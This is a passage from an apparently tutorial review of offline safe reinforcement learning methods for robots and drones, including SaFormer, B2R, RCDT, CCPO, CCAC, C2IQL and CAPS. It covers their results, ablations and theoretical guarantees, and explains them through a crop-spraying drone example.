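Zhang and colleagues used existing logs for three simulated robots, recorded by policies that had no cost limit, and defined the cost afterwards as the total torque in the joints. Users are more likely to have logs like these than logs made by varying the cost threshold. For each log, the researchers set four limits, at the 10th, 20th, 30th and 50th percentiles of the trajectory costs. On the three logs for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, SaFormer met 11 of the 12 limits using one policy per log.

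The percentiles seem stricter than they are because the logged costs are so close together. The table lists the limits, SaFormer's costs, and the cost of an ordinary Decision Transformer with no cost input.

| HalfCheetah log | Limits | SaFormer's costs | Unconstrained cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4490, 4503, 4511, 4526 | 4487, 4498, 4501, 4509 | 4532 |
| Medium-replay | 3928, 4257, 4422, 4493 | 4203, 4234, 4381, 4412 | 4449 |
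| Medium-expert | 4201, 4215, 4224, 4266 | 4181, 4204, 4212, 4229 | 4479 |

On the medium log, the strictest and loosest limits differ by 0.8%, and the unconstrained transformer exceeded the strictest by less than 1%. On medium-replay, it met the loosest limit. SaFormer missed the only limit that was far below the others, 3928. These results show fine control over a narrow band of costs, whereas a farm that halves its speeding allowance needs control over a much wider one.

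The other two robots had a wider spread of limits, and SaFormer did worse on them. It met 10 of 12 limits on Hopper and 5 of 12 on Walker2d, for a total of 26 of 36 over all nine logs. On Walker2d's medium log, it incurred a cost of 3039 under a limit of 1877. Low costs on these robots are also ambiguous, because an episode ends when the robot falls over, and a robot that falls early uses little torque. Many of the lowest-cost trajectories probably end in early falls.

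Zhang and colleagues also ran SaFormer without its cost critic at the three looser limits on each log. Going by the published costs, SaFormer met 22 of these 27 limits with the critic and 5 without it. On the HalfCheetah medium-expert log, the version without the critic had costs of 4305, 4308 and 4306 at limits of 4215, 4224 and 4266. The cost inputs had almost no effect there, and nearly all the adaptation to the limit came from the critic's filter.

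In their last test, Zhang and colleagues set limits lower than any cost in the training data. They removed every trajectory that cost less than 3928 from the medium-replay log, then requested limits from 3700 to 3900. The cost fell from 4164 to 4046 as the limit fell, but it stayed 264 to 346 units too high. They then let the robot collect 200 new trajectories in the simulator, aiming each time for 95% of the limit, and continued training on the enlarged log. After that the robot met all five limits, but collecting new trajectories broke the rule that the learner gets no new episodes.

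## When does a sequence model obey the cost target it is given?

A farm that asks its drone for 70 cells with at most 20 seconds above the safe speed would be glad to get 75 cells with 12 seconds. But a sequence model tries to match the 20, just as it does the 70. Bai and colleagues work out what such a model would do under ideal conditions and how far the result could be from the request. They and *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* then change the training in quite different ways so that the model treats the cost target as an upper limit.

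### The ideal model copies whatever hit the target

Suppose the log is unlimited and the network can represent any policy. Let $F(s)$ be the pair of total reward and total cost that the user requests from state $s$ onwards. Training a Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) then leads to the policy

$$\pi_F(a \mid s) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(F(s) \mid s, a)}{P(F(s) \mid s)} .$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, and $P(F(s) \mid s,a)$ is the probability that a logged flight taking action $a$ in state $s$ produced exactly the requested pair. The model shifts the pilots' action probabilities towards the actions that most often led to that pair.

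Say half the pilots went east at take-off and half went west. One in five eastbound flights ended with exactly 70 cells and 20 seconds, and so did one in ten westbound flights, which makes 15% overall. Asked for that pair, the model goes east with probability $0.5 \times 0.2 / 0.15 = 2/3$. Now suppose all the other westbound flights ended with 75 cells and 12 seconds. West is plainly the better direction, but those flights missed the requested pair, so they count for nothing and the model still prefers east. (A real network blends nearby targets and would be less literal.)

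Lucky outcomes in the log cause a worse problem. Suppose fast flight always sprays 90 cells, and its cost is 60 seconds on 99 flights out of 100 but only 10 seconds on the other, because of a headwind. If no other action in the log produced 90 cells at a cost of 10 seconds, a model given that pair as its target puts all its weight on fast flight. It then flies fast every time, at an average cost of $0.99 \times 60 + 0.01 \times 10 = 59.5$ seconds, almost six times the target.

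### The coverage bound

Bai and colleagues limit the gap between request and result under three assumptions:

- **Coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy hits the requested pair with probability at least $\alpha$.
- **Near determinism.** At each step, the chance that the reward, the cost or the next state differs from a fixed function of the state and action is at most $\varepsilon$.
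- **Consistency.** The request falls by the reward and cost of each step, as it does under CDT's subtraction rule.

For an episode of $H$ steps, let $J_R$ and $J_C$ be the policy's average total reward and cost, and $F_R$ and $F_C$ the two requested numbers. Then, for some fixed constant $k$,

$$\mathbb{E}[F_R(s_1)] - J_R \;\le\; k\,\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2 ,$$

and the same inequality holds with $F_C$ and $J_C$. The proof closely follows an earlier one for reward alone, in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022).

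The $H^2$ is the product of two factors of $H$. Something unexpected happens at each step with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so it happens somewhere in the episode with probability at most $\varepsilon H$. If each step earns at most 1, it changes the total by an amount on the order of $H$. The $1/\alpha$ comes from the denominator of the policy formula, because dividing by a small probability magnifies the influence of trajectories that hit the target by luck. In the headwind example, if a third of the pilots flew fast, only one logged flight in 300 hit the requested pair, and all of those flights did so by luck.

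Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the bracket from 12 to 1,002. Because this is an upper bound, the error itself need not grow 80-fold. With $H = 200$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $k = 1$, the two bounds are 48 and 4,008. The return of a 200-step episode cannot exceed 200, so the second bound does not constrain the error. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the bound is zero however rare the target is.

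That last case assumes an unlimited log. In a log of 2,000 flights, an $\alpha$ of 0.001 means about two examples to learn from, which is a problem even in a perfectly predictable world. The definition of $\alpha$ is also hard to apply to robots, because continuous rewards almost never match a requested total exactly, so you would have to round them into bins before measuring coverage.

As printed, the cost half of the theorem limits only how far the cost can fall *below* the target, which is the harmless direction. The proof seems to cover overshoot too, since its main steps bound the absolute gap between the cost and the target.

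Still, Bai and colleagues draw a reasonable practical lesson. The log often contains few examples that combine high reward with low cost, so setting those targets is not enough to make the policy achieve both.

### B2R: making every safe flight an example

Boundary-to-Region (B2R) is motivated by a related shortage of examples. If a user sets the cost target to κ = 20, an ordinary sequence model draws mainly on training flights that cost about 20. There may be few of these, and a small error near the limit is enough to exceed it. Flights that cost 5 or 12 also satisfy the limit, but the model has learned to associate them with other targets.

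B2R's remedy has two main steps. It deletes every trajectory that cost more than κ, then raises the cost-to-go labels of the rest by a constant:

$$\hat C'_t = \hat C_t + \big(\kappa - C(\tau)\big).$$

For κ = 20, the three kinds of flight become:

| Flight | Cells | Actual cost | Original label at take-off | New label at take-off | New label at landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
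| Medium | 70 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Fast | 90 | 60 | 60 | deleted | deleted |

A label of 20 now means "at most 20 more", so the cost target acts as a ceiling. The return-to-go is unchanged and still selects the flight. A request for 40 cells selects the slow flight, and a request for 70 selects the medium one.

The new label is κ minus the cost the trajectory has already incurred, which is the remaining budget the policy will receive at deployment. CDT's relabelling shifts cost in the same way, but only for copies of the best trajectories, and it also raises their returns.

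B2R also replaces the transformer's usual position markers with *rotary position embeddings*, which encode how far apart two steps are instead of where each falls in the sequence. Otherwise, it trains the model in the usual way, to predict the logged actions.

### One run per threshold, unless the copies are mixed

In this form, B2R needs a new training run for each threshold. The threshold κ determines which trajectories are kept and how they are all labeled, so the training data for κ = 20 contains no episodes whose labels start at 10 or 40.

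An appendix to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests a workaround that filters and shifts the log separately for κ = 10, 20 and 40, merges the three results, and trains one model on the mixture. A flight with a cost of 5 then appears three times, with labels starting at 10, 20 and 40. The table gives reward, followed by cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Task | κ | Separate models | One model for all three |
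|---|---|---|---|
| Easy road, sparse traffic | 10 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.70 / 0.48 |
| | 20 | 0.80 / 1.08 | 0.81 / 1.12 |
| | 40 | 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.70 |
| BallCircle | 10 | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.68 / 0.90 |
| | 20 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| | 40 | 0.65 / 0.16 | 0.73 / 0.39 |
| AntVelocity | 10 | 0.98 / 0.45 | 1.00 / 0.73 |
| | 20 | 0.99 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 0.53 |
| | 40 | 1.00 / 0.34 | 0.99 / 0.32 |

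One shared model did almost as well here as separate models. But the test used only the three thresholds in the training mixture, so it doesn't show how the model behaves at 15 or 30. On BallCircle, the shared model's actual cost was about 15 at both κ = 20 and κ = 40, so it made little use of the loosest limit. This may be because the target is a ceiling, so "at most 40" covers every trajectory with a cost below 40, and only the requested return can push the policy towards the higher-cost ones.

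### Which parts of B2R matter

The ablation removed one part at a time on nine DSRL tasks. Without the label shift, cost rose on nearly all tasks and often exceeded the limit, while reward stayed the same. Without the filter, cost rose and varied more between training runs, and reward was slightly higher on some tasks. With standard position markers, cost was higher and reward was lower on several tasks, including CarCircle and HopperVelocity.

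Another experiment compares four ways of making the labels start at κ. *Shift* is the default. *Avg* spreads the unused allowance evenly over the steps, *Rand* scatters it at random, and *Scale* multiplies every label by $\kappa / C(\tau)$. All four did better than unchanged labels, and Shift gave the best balance of reward and cost. Scale sometimes earned more reward but exceeded the limit more often. One likely reason is that only Shift matches the deployment rule. If a flight's total cost is 5 and κ is 20, Scale teaches the model that each second of speeding uses up four units of budget, but at deployment each second uses up one.

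A sceptic might suspect that B2R is just a safety margin in disguise, since many of its examples cost less than κ. To check, the same paper gave CDT cost targets of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the real limit:

| Method | AntVelocity | CarCircle | Medium road, medium traffic | Hard road, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2R | 0.99 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.63 | 0.48 / 0.58 |
| CDT at 70% | 0.95 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 1.85 | 0.19 / 0.40 |
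| CDT at 80% | 0.99 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.87 / 1.97 | 0.20 / 0.40 |
| CDT at 100% | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 1.92 | 0.25 / 0.65 |

On the two robot tasks, CDT with a margin does about as well as B2R. On the driving tasks, a margin doesn't help. CDT's cost on the medium road hardly responds to the target, and its reward on the hard road is about half of B2R's.

B2R still needs enough safe trajectories. With κ at 10 and only 5% of them left, its cost was about 2.5 times the limit on BallCircle and 2.4 times on DroneCircle. With 20% left, it met the limit on both, but its cost on the medium road was 2.57 times the limit.

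*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers a theorem that violations of the cost threshold $\kappa$ are exponentially unlikely, but I don't think the proof establishes it. The proof assumes that the policy's planned cost is at most $\kappa - \delta/2$, for a safety margin $\delta$, and shows that the accumulated error is probably at most $\delta$. Together, these bounds allow a cost of $\kappa + \delta/2$, which is above the threshold. If $\kappa = 20$ and $\delta = 4$, for example, the cost could be 22.

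### RCDT: a penalty that isn't the target

Bai and colleagues keep the whole log and leave the cost labels as they are. Their Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer (RCDT) minimises

$$-\sum_{\tau}\sum_t W_\tau \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t) \;-\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}[Q_r(s,a)] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c(s,a)] ,$$

where $o_t$ includes the two targets and the recent steps. The first term is CDT's imitation loss with a weight on each trajectory. The others use a reward critic and a cost critic, which learn from Bellman updates, to pull the policy towards valuable actions and away from costly ones.

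The trajectory weight is

$$W_\tau = e^{\,p R(\tau)} \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(q\,(c_{\lim} - C(\tau))\big) .$$

The weight grows with reward and shrinks as cost passes a reference level $c_{\lim}$. The constants $p$ and $q$ set how sharply it changes. With $p = 0.02$, $q = 0.1$ and $c_{\lim} = 20$, slow flights get a weight of 1.8, medium flights 2.0 and fast flights 0.1.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ follows the plain multiplier update from single-threshold methods, except that a fixed reference level $\kappa_{\text{ref}}$ replaces the user's limit. If the cost critic's predictions for the policy's actions average 30 and $\kappa_{\text{ref}}$ is 10, each update adds 0.006 to $\lambda$ at the experiments' step size of 0.0003.

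The experiments fix the reference level, a training setting, at 10 for every task, even where the test limits are 20, 40 and 80. The policy receives the cost-to-go of each logged trajectory during training and the user's κ at deployment, but never the reference level. Keeping the reference level fixed while the targets vary avoids the instability that Liu and colleagues expected from varying κ under a single multiplier.

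The separation isn't complete, though, because the penalty and the trajectory weights discourage costly actions at every target, including a generous one. Fast flights are preferable on a farm that allows 60 seconds, but RCDT has learned to favor them less. Hu and colleagues avoid a reference threshold in their own transformer by giving the cost penalty a fixed strength, scaled by the typical size of the critic's predictions. This penalty also applies at every target. They also train two cost critics and use the lower prediction in the Bellman target, a practice Xu and colleagues avoided because it encourages underestimating cost.

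### Which parts of RCDT matter

The ablation covers three tasks in which a robot must move forward without breaking a speed limit. Each entry lists reward and then cost, averaged over cost limits of 20, 40 and 80.

| Version | SwimmerVelocity | HopperVelocity | Walker2dVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.63 / 0.30 | 0.61 / 0.22 | 0.79 / 0.03 |
| RCDT without cost penalty | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.08 |
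| RCDT without reward critic | 0.66 / 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.52 | 0.78 / 0.01 |
| RCDT without trajectory weights | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.04 |
| RCDT | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.01 |

The penalty lowers cost without reducing reward, as intended. The trajectory weights lower cost here about as much as the penalty does, and more on HopperVelocity, although Bai and colleagues describe them mainly as a way to raise reward.

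These three tasks are an easy test of the penalty, since plain CDT already averages well under the cost limit on all of them. On two, RCDT uses more of the allowed cost than CDT and gets more reward in return. That is useful, but it gives little evidence about whether the penalty can correct a policy that ignores its cost target. The averages also don't show how cost changed as the limit changed.

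Two further tests used thinned logs from five such tasks. One removed the 20% to 40% of trajectories with the highest rewards, and the other kept only the two extremes of the reward range. RCDT's average cost stayed within the limit on all 30 thinned logs, while CDT's exceeded it on two. Reward was less robust to thinning. On HopperVelocity, removing the 40% of trajectories with the highest rewards reduced RCDT's reward from 0.80 to 0.46, though CDT's fell to 0.27. On SwimmerVelocity with the same cut, CDT's reward was 0.63 and RCDT's was 0.43, and both kept their average cost within the limit.

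## How can a critic learn values for every threshold at once?

RCDT's cost critic predicts the same cost for an action in a given state, whatever threshold the user sets. But the cost of turning east depends on how the drone flies afterwards, and a drone that is allowed to speed for 60 seconds flies differently from one that is allowed to speed for 10. A critic that works for every threshold has to estimate $Q_c(s,a,\kappa)$, the future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a policy with threshold $\kappa$. The reward critic also needs $\kappa$ as an input.

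Adding the input is easy. The hard part is learning values for thresholds that nobody flew under.

### Appending the threshold to the state

Yao and colleagues tried the simple approach with online training by appending κ to the state in two standard actor-critic methods with multipliers, SAC-Lag and DDPG-Lag. They used the same training thresholds (20, 40 and 60) and test thresholds as for the blended policies. Across five robot tasks, the policies exceeded the limit by an average of 9.6 units with SAC-Lag and 14.4 with DDPG-Lag.

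Unfamiliar thresholds explain only part of the problem. In the published averages, the SAC-Lag version exceeded the limit by about 7 units at the three thresholds it had trained on and by about 10 at the others. Yao and colleagues think three thresholds were too few for the policy to learn to distinguish between them.

The paper's own method, Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization (CCPO), was trained at the same three thresholds and exceeded the limit by only 1.2 units on average. It also earned more reward than the SAC-Lag version on three of the five tasks.

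### CCPO: one description of the state, one of the threshold

CCPO's critics split each prediction into two parts:

$$Q(s,a,\kappa) = \psi(s,a)^\top z(\kappa) .$$

Here $\psi$ is a list of numbers that describes the state and action, and $z$ is a list of weights that depends only on the threshold. Suppose $\psi = (30, 20)$ for some stretch of flight, with $z(20) = (0.2, 0.3)$ and $z(40) = (0.4, 0.5)$. The predicted costs are $6 + 6 = 12$ at κ = 20 and $12 + 10 = 22$ at κ = 40. If $z$ changes smoothly, $z(30)$ is about $(0.3, 0.4)$ and the predicted cost is about 17. Every state shares the same $z$, so the critic only has to interpolate one curve between the training thresholds.

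Yao and colleagues prove that the error at unseen thresholds shrinks as the number of evenly spaced training thresholds grows. The proof assumes that the best policy's values split this way and that each entry of $z$ is a polynomial in κ plus random noise. In the three-speed example, the value of an extra second of speeding drops abruptly at κ = 20, which a polynomial can only approximate.

The policy learns in two steps. For each threshold, CCPO first calculates an improved set of action probabilities:

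$$q_\kappa(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, \kappa)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a,\kappa) - \lambda_\kappa\, Q_c(s,a,\kappa)}{\eta_\kappa}\right) .$$

A small convex optimisation finds the multiplier $\lambda_\kappa$ that meets the limit and the number $\eta_\kappa$ that keeps the new policy close to the old one. Suppose the old policy picks slow, medium and fast flight equally often, and $\eta$ is fixed at 10 for simplicity. At κ = 10 the multiplier is about 2.46, and the drone flies slowly two thirds of the time and at medium speed otherwise. At κ = 20 the multiplier is about 1.09, and the drone flies at medium speed 74% of the time.

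In the second step, one network learns through supervised training to reproduce these probabilities for many thresholds, including some that no agent has flown under. Each threshold has its own multiplier, so updates for tight and loose thresholds don't undo each other.

The ablation suggests that the split critic matters most for safety. Without it, the average excess rose from 1.2 to 5.9 units and reward fell by 19%. Without the two-step policy update, the excess was 2.0 units and reward fell by 16%.

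CCPO's updates can reuse old data, but the data must come from agents that act under known cost limits, so that each recorded step includes the limit its agent was trying to meet. If a critic underestimates the cost of a risky action, an agent will eventually try that action and record its real cost. An ordinary log doesn't include these limits, and a critic trained only on that log can't be corrected by trying the action.

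### A log in which nobody goes over budget

The Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic (CCAC), from Guo and colleagues, fills in the missing limits with the labels described at the start, setting each trajectory's initial budget to its total cost. The critics and the policy take the remaining budget, $b$, as an input. Guo and colleagues treat the whole log as if one behaviour policy chose every action to suit its budget, even if the flights came from many pilots.

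These labels have an awkward consequence. Every logged flight finishes with exactly zero left, so no flight in the log ever exceeds its budget. Now imagine a cost critic that ignores the state and the action and just returns $b$. With $\gamma = 1$, the Bellman target for a step that costs $c$ is

$$c + (b - c) = b ,$$

which is what the critic already returns. This useless critic passes every check that the log can provide. It also never predicts a cost above the budget, so a policy trained with it could chase reward freely.

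The log needs examples of a drone with 10 seconds left that flies as if it had 60. CCAC makes them artificially.

### Generating and marking the bad examples

The generator is a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together. One compresses a logged state, action and budget into a short code, and the other rebuilds the state and action from the code and the budget. Training also keeps the distribution of codes close to a standard normal. Afterwards, CCAC can draw a random code, choose any $b$, and generate a new state-action pair of the kind that occurs with that budget. BCQ and CPQ use similar networks, but theirs generate only actions and don't use the budget.

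A classifier, $h(s,a,b)$, then estimates the probability that a state-action pair will exceed the budget $b$. To train it, CCAC takes a logged pair with budget $b$ and draws a second budget $\bar b$ at random from the log. If $b > \bar b$, the pair is labeled over budget for $\bar b$; otherwise, it is labeled within budget. The autoencoder's reconstructions of logged pairs get the same labels as the originals, because CCAC assumes that similar actions in similar states lead to similar costs. CCAC marks a generated pair as over budget if the classifier's probability is above 0.5.

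With enough data, that probability approaches the share of logged flights through the same state and action that cost more than the budget. This should protect CCAC from the errors that lucky flights cause in sequence models. In the headwind example, only one fast flight in 100 cost as little as 10 seconds. Given a budget of 10, the generator may well propose fast flight, because that lucky flight was the only fast one with that label. The classifier would estimate a 99% chance of exceeding 10 and mark the action.

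The share also depends on what the pilots did next. If most pilots who turned east then sped up, the classifier will mark the turn, even though a drone could turn east and stay slow.

### Training the critics and the policy

The cost critic learns from ordinary Bellman updates on the log, with one added constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{marked pairs}}\big[Q_c(s,a,b)\big] \ge L .$$

Guo and colleagues suggest requiring the critic's average output to be at least $L$, a level above the highest budget in the log. A multiplier, $\lambda_c$, enforces this constraint and grows whenever the average is below $L$. A critic that just returns the budget $b$ can no longer satisfy the constraint, because its average can't exceed the highest budget.

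The reward critic learns only from ordinary Bellman updates. The policy then maximises the average $Q_r(s,a,b)$ for every budget $b$ in the log, while keeping the average $Q_c(s,a,b)$ at or below $b$. As in CCPO, each budget has its own multiplier, which here comes from a small network. Without the budget as an input, the policy would have to keep every flight within the smallest budget in the log.

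CCAC trains the generator and classifier first, then holds them fixed. Guo and colleagues warn that training everything at once can be unstable, because pairs marked badly early in training would corrupt the cost critic.

### One flight through the algorithm

Suppose a logged flight sprayed 70 cells and spent 20 seconds above the safe speed:

| Stretch | Cells sprayed | Seconds spent | Budget before | Budget after |
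|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 25 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Take stretch 2, which began with 17 seconds left and 55 cells still to come.

1. **Classifier.** If CCAC draws a second budget of 30, the stretch is an example of staying within budget. If it draws 12, the stretch is an example of going over. Say the trained classifier gives a probability of 0.3 at a budget of 17 and 0.8 at 12.
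2. **Generator.** For a budget of 12, the generator happens to produce a near copy of stretch 2. Since 0.8 is above 0.5, CCAC marks it.
3. **Cost critic.** At the logged budget of 17, the Bellman target is 9 plus the cost predicted with 8 left. If that prediction is 8, the target is 17. At a budget of 12, the critic had predicted a cost of 12. The most expensive flight in the log cost 60, so $L$ is 70, and training pushes the prediction up towards 70.
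4. **Policy.** The alternative to flying like the pilot is a slower stretch, with 45 cells to come at a predicted cost of 10. Let the multiplier be 0.5 at both budgets. With 17 seconds left, the pilot's choice scores $55 - 0.5 \times 17 = 46.5$ and the slower one scores 40, so the drone copies the pilot. With 12 left, the pilot's choice scores $55 - 0.5 \times 70 = 20$, and the drone slows down. Before the push it would have scored 49 and won.

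At deployment, a farm might set κ to 15. If the drone uses 3 seconds on the first stretch, it reaches the second with 12 left and flies it more slowly than the pilot did.

### An unusual meaning of "out-of-distribution"

Guo and colleagues call the over-budget pairs "out-of-distribution", a term that normally means rare or absent in the log. In their sense, fast flight is out-of-distribution for a drone with 10 seconds left, even if most of the log is fast flight. The untried turn at the trees is out-of-distribution in the ordinary sense, but in theirs only if it would exceed the budget.

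Theorem 4.1 shows that the cost critic's estimate for a state-action pair converges to the true future cost plus a penalty. The penalty grows with how common the pair is among the marked pairs relative to the log, and it includes discounted penalties from the states and actions that follow. With a large enough multiplier $\lambda_c$, every marked pair's estimate is at least $L$. For example, if a pair has a true cost of 20, is twice as common among the marked pairs as in the log, and $L$ is 70, a multiplier of 50 is enough even without the later penalties.

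The theorem applies only if the log could contain every marked pair *under the same budget*. Logged flights always finish on budget, so such a pair must sometimes keep within the budget, even if it usually doesn't. The lucky fast flight meets this condition, but an action that no pilot ever tried does not, so the theorem doesn't cover the errors that usually trouble offline critics. It also doesn't show that the finished policy will keep to its budget, because it concerns only the critic's estimates.

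Guo and colleagues argue that the inflated costs still keep the policy close to the data. To check, they replaced the reward critic with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method whose training targets never use unlogged actions. On five tasks, the average reward went from 0.91 to 0.90 and the average cost from 0.47 to 0.43 times the limit, so errors from unlogged actions probably weren't building up in the original reward critic's targets. But the policy update was the same, and it could still make the policy favor unlogged actions with inflated values.

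### Which parts of CCAC matter

The main ablation compared training with over-budget examples from the generator and classifier, from logged pairs matched with budgets they would exceed, from both, and from neither. Removing the generator and classifier raised cost substantially and lowered reward moderately on the Run and Circle tasks. The logged pairs alone helped only a little, and adding them to the generated examples made hardly any difference. Guo and colleagues attributed this to the limited size of the log.

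A simpler baseline, CQL-Sauté, gives the remaining budget as an input to a conservative offline learner, which then only maximises reward. Across nine tasks with limits of 5 or 10, its cost averaged 2.29 times the limit and exceeded the limit on five tasks. CCAC's cost averaged 0.39 times the limit and stayed within the limit on all nine. Adding the budget as an input was therefore not enough on its own in the offline setting either.

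CCAC's cost varies widely between episodes, which its average doesn't show. On CarCircle its mean cost was 0.73 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.95. The figures would be about the same if one episode in eight had a cost of six times the limit and the rest had none. A policy that tracks its remaining budget could in principle keep every episode within the limit, but CCAC's policy evidently exceeded it in some episodes.

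CCAC still performed fairly well with less data. On six tasks, cutting the data to a quarter lowered the average reward from 0.91 to 0.84 and raised the average cost from 0.30 to 0.66 times the limit. CarCircle was the only task where the cost exceeded the limit, at 1.10 times.

### Budgets that change or are missing from the log

Guo and colleagues varied the starting budget without retraining CCAC. Its cost rose and fell with the budget and stayed below it, even when the budget was small. They then ran two harder tests.

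In the first test, they doubled the budget halfway through each episode, from 5 to 10 or from 10 to 20. Budgets only fall in the training data, so a rise was new. CCAC stayed within the limit without losing reward. But a policy that ignored the extra allowance would also have stayed within the limit. The policy also receives only the current budget, so its input after a rise is the same as in an episode that reached the halfway point with more budget left. A sudden cut, like the operator's order to keep ten units in reserve, would have been a stricter test.

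For the second, they deleted every trajectory that cost less than 10 on the Run and Circle tasks, or less than 20 on the Velocity tasks. They then retrained the methods and tested them with cost limits half as large. The table gives average reward, then cost as a multiple of the limit. Unlike DSRL's reward scale, this one runs from the worst to the best logged trajectory *within the budget*.

| Method | Full log | Low-cost trajectories deleted |
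|---|---|---|
| CCAC | 0.91 / 0.39 | 0.85 / 0.25 |
| CDT | 0.90 / 1.84 | 0.91 / 2.41 |
| CQL-Sauté | 0.55 / 2.29 | 0.45 / 4.91 |

After the deletion, CCAC met the limit on all nine tasks, while CDT exceeded it on all nine. This is the strongest evidence that CCAC can achieve lower costs than those in its log, which SaFormer failed to do in a similar test.

Part of the explanation is that the deletion removed only low *starting* budgets. Each step in these tasks costs either 0 or 1, so in a flight that cost 20 in total, the remaining budget still falls through 9, 8, 7 and so on, and the critic learns from all of those steps. It has to apply what it learned late in an episode to the start of one. Guo and colleagues also attribute the result to safe stretches within unsafe trajectories. A sequence model such as CDT could use the same stretches, but CDT also needs a target reward, and the log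 may contain no example of that reward at such a low cost.

Guo and colleagues say the generator is the likely bottleneck when states and actions have many dimensions. The robots in their tests provide positions and speeds, but for a drone with a camera, the generator would have to produce whole images.

### C2IQL: staying inside the log

CCAC also sets its budget as a plain sum of costs but compares it with a critic's estimate that discounts later costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 300-step flight that spends 20 seconds speeding, spread evenly, has a discounted cost of about 6.3. Even an accurate critic would therefore place that flight within a budget of 10, although its costs sum to 20. The push on marked pairs raises the critic's estimates, which may be why CCAC's measured costs were still low.

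*C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) addresses this mismatch. Its method, constraint-conditioned implicit Q-learning, uses a model to reconstruct the undiscounted total cost from the discounted estimate, so that the policy's cost and the threshold are in the same units. The method also conditions on the threshold, so the limit can change.

C2IQL also handles unlogged actions differently. CCAC generates new state-action pairs and raises the predicted cost of the bad ones, while C2IQL never evaluates an action outside the log. Liu and colleagues explain that it uses *expectile regression*, which estimates the value of the better logged actions without testing any others. If the log contains slow, medium and fast flight equally often, with values of 40, 70 and 90 cells, ordinary regression gives the mean of 66.7. Expectile regression at a level of 0.9 counts errors nine times as heavily when the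 estimate is too low, which raises the estimate to 83.6.

That higher estimate corresponds to a policy that mostly flies fast, so the cost estimate has to describe the same policy. The plain average cost in this log is 28.3 seconds, but it rises to 51.4 seconds with the weights that produced 83.6 cells. C2IQL therefore estimates cost under the policy implied by its reward values. It also extends the reward update to account for the constraint.

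## How can actions or plans be selected to fit the limit at run time?

CCAC and C2IQL train their critics for a range of thresholds. Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching (CAPS; Chemingui et al., 2024) trains its networks without giving them a threshold. It uses the limit κ only in a comparison it makes when the drone is about to act. TREBI and SDGD generate a plan for a whole stretch of flight at once and steer it towards staying within the remaining budget.

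### Two policies and a filter

In its basic form, CAPS trains one policy to seek reward regardless of cost and another to minimise cost regardless of reward, with a critic for each. At every step, both policies propose an action. If $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, CAPS then does the following:

1. It keeps each proposal for which $Q_c(s,a) + c_{<t} \le \kappa$.
2. Of the proposals it kept, it takes the one with the highest $Q_r(s,a)$.
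3. If it kept none, it takes the one with the lowest $Q_c(s,a)$.

Suppose κ is 20 seconds above the safe speed and the drone has already spent 12.

| Proposal | Predicted cells | Predicted cost | Cost so far plus predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50 | 11 | 23 |
| Slow | 30 | 6 | 18 |

Only the slow proposal passes, so the drone slows down. If the operator raised κ to 25, both would pass and the drone would fly fast. If the operator cut κ to 15, neither would pass, but the drone would still take the slow one and finish at about 18.

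$Q_c$ comes from training the cost-minimising policy, so the predicted cost of 11 is for taking this one action and then being as careful as possible, not for flying fast for the rest of the trip. The filter therefore checks whether the drone could still stay within the limit by flying carefully after this action. A pilot does much the same by flying outward until the battery holds just enough charge to get home.

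As a result, CAPS tends to use its budget early. $Q_r$ predicts the reward from continuing to seek reward with no limit, so it can't account for the drone gaining more by saving its eight seconds of speeding for an open stretch later. The fast proposal is usually chosen as long as it passes. Chemingui and colleagues describe the selection step as a heuristic. A critic that takes the remaining budget as an input, like CCAC's, could in principle learn to save some of it.

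CAPS can be built around any offline method that trains a critic and derives a policy from it. The better of the two versions that Chemingui and colleagues tested uses IQL. It trains each policy to imitate logged actions, with more weight on the good ones:

$$\max_{\pi_k} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[ e^{\beta (A_r - \lambda_k A_c)} \log \pi_k(a \mid s) \Big] .$$

The *advantages* $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the critics' values for the logged action minus their values for the state as a whole. In the experiments, $\beta$ is 3. The reward-seeking policy uses only $A_r$ and the cost-minimising policy uses only $-A_c$. Any further policies use the full formula, each with its own fixed $\lambda_k$. They need no critics of their own, so adding them takes little extra computation. The other version (SAC+BC) combines soft actor-critic, a standard online method, with a penalty on the squared distance from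 the logged action.

### The guarantee

Let $V_c(s)$ be the least future cost that any policy could achieve from state $s$, let $b_t$ be the remaining budget, and let $T$ be the last step. Chemingui and colleagues prove that CAPS's expected future cost is at most

$$\max\{V_c(s),\, b_t\} + (T-t)\,\varepsilon .$$

Without the last term, this means that the drone stays within its budget on average if it can, and otherwise does no worse than the most careful policy.

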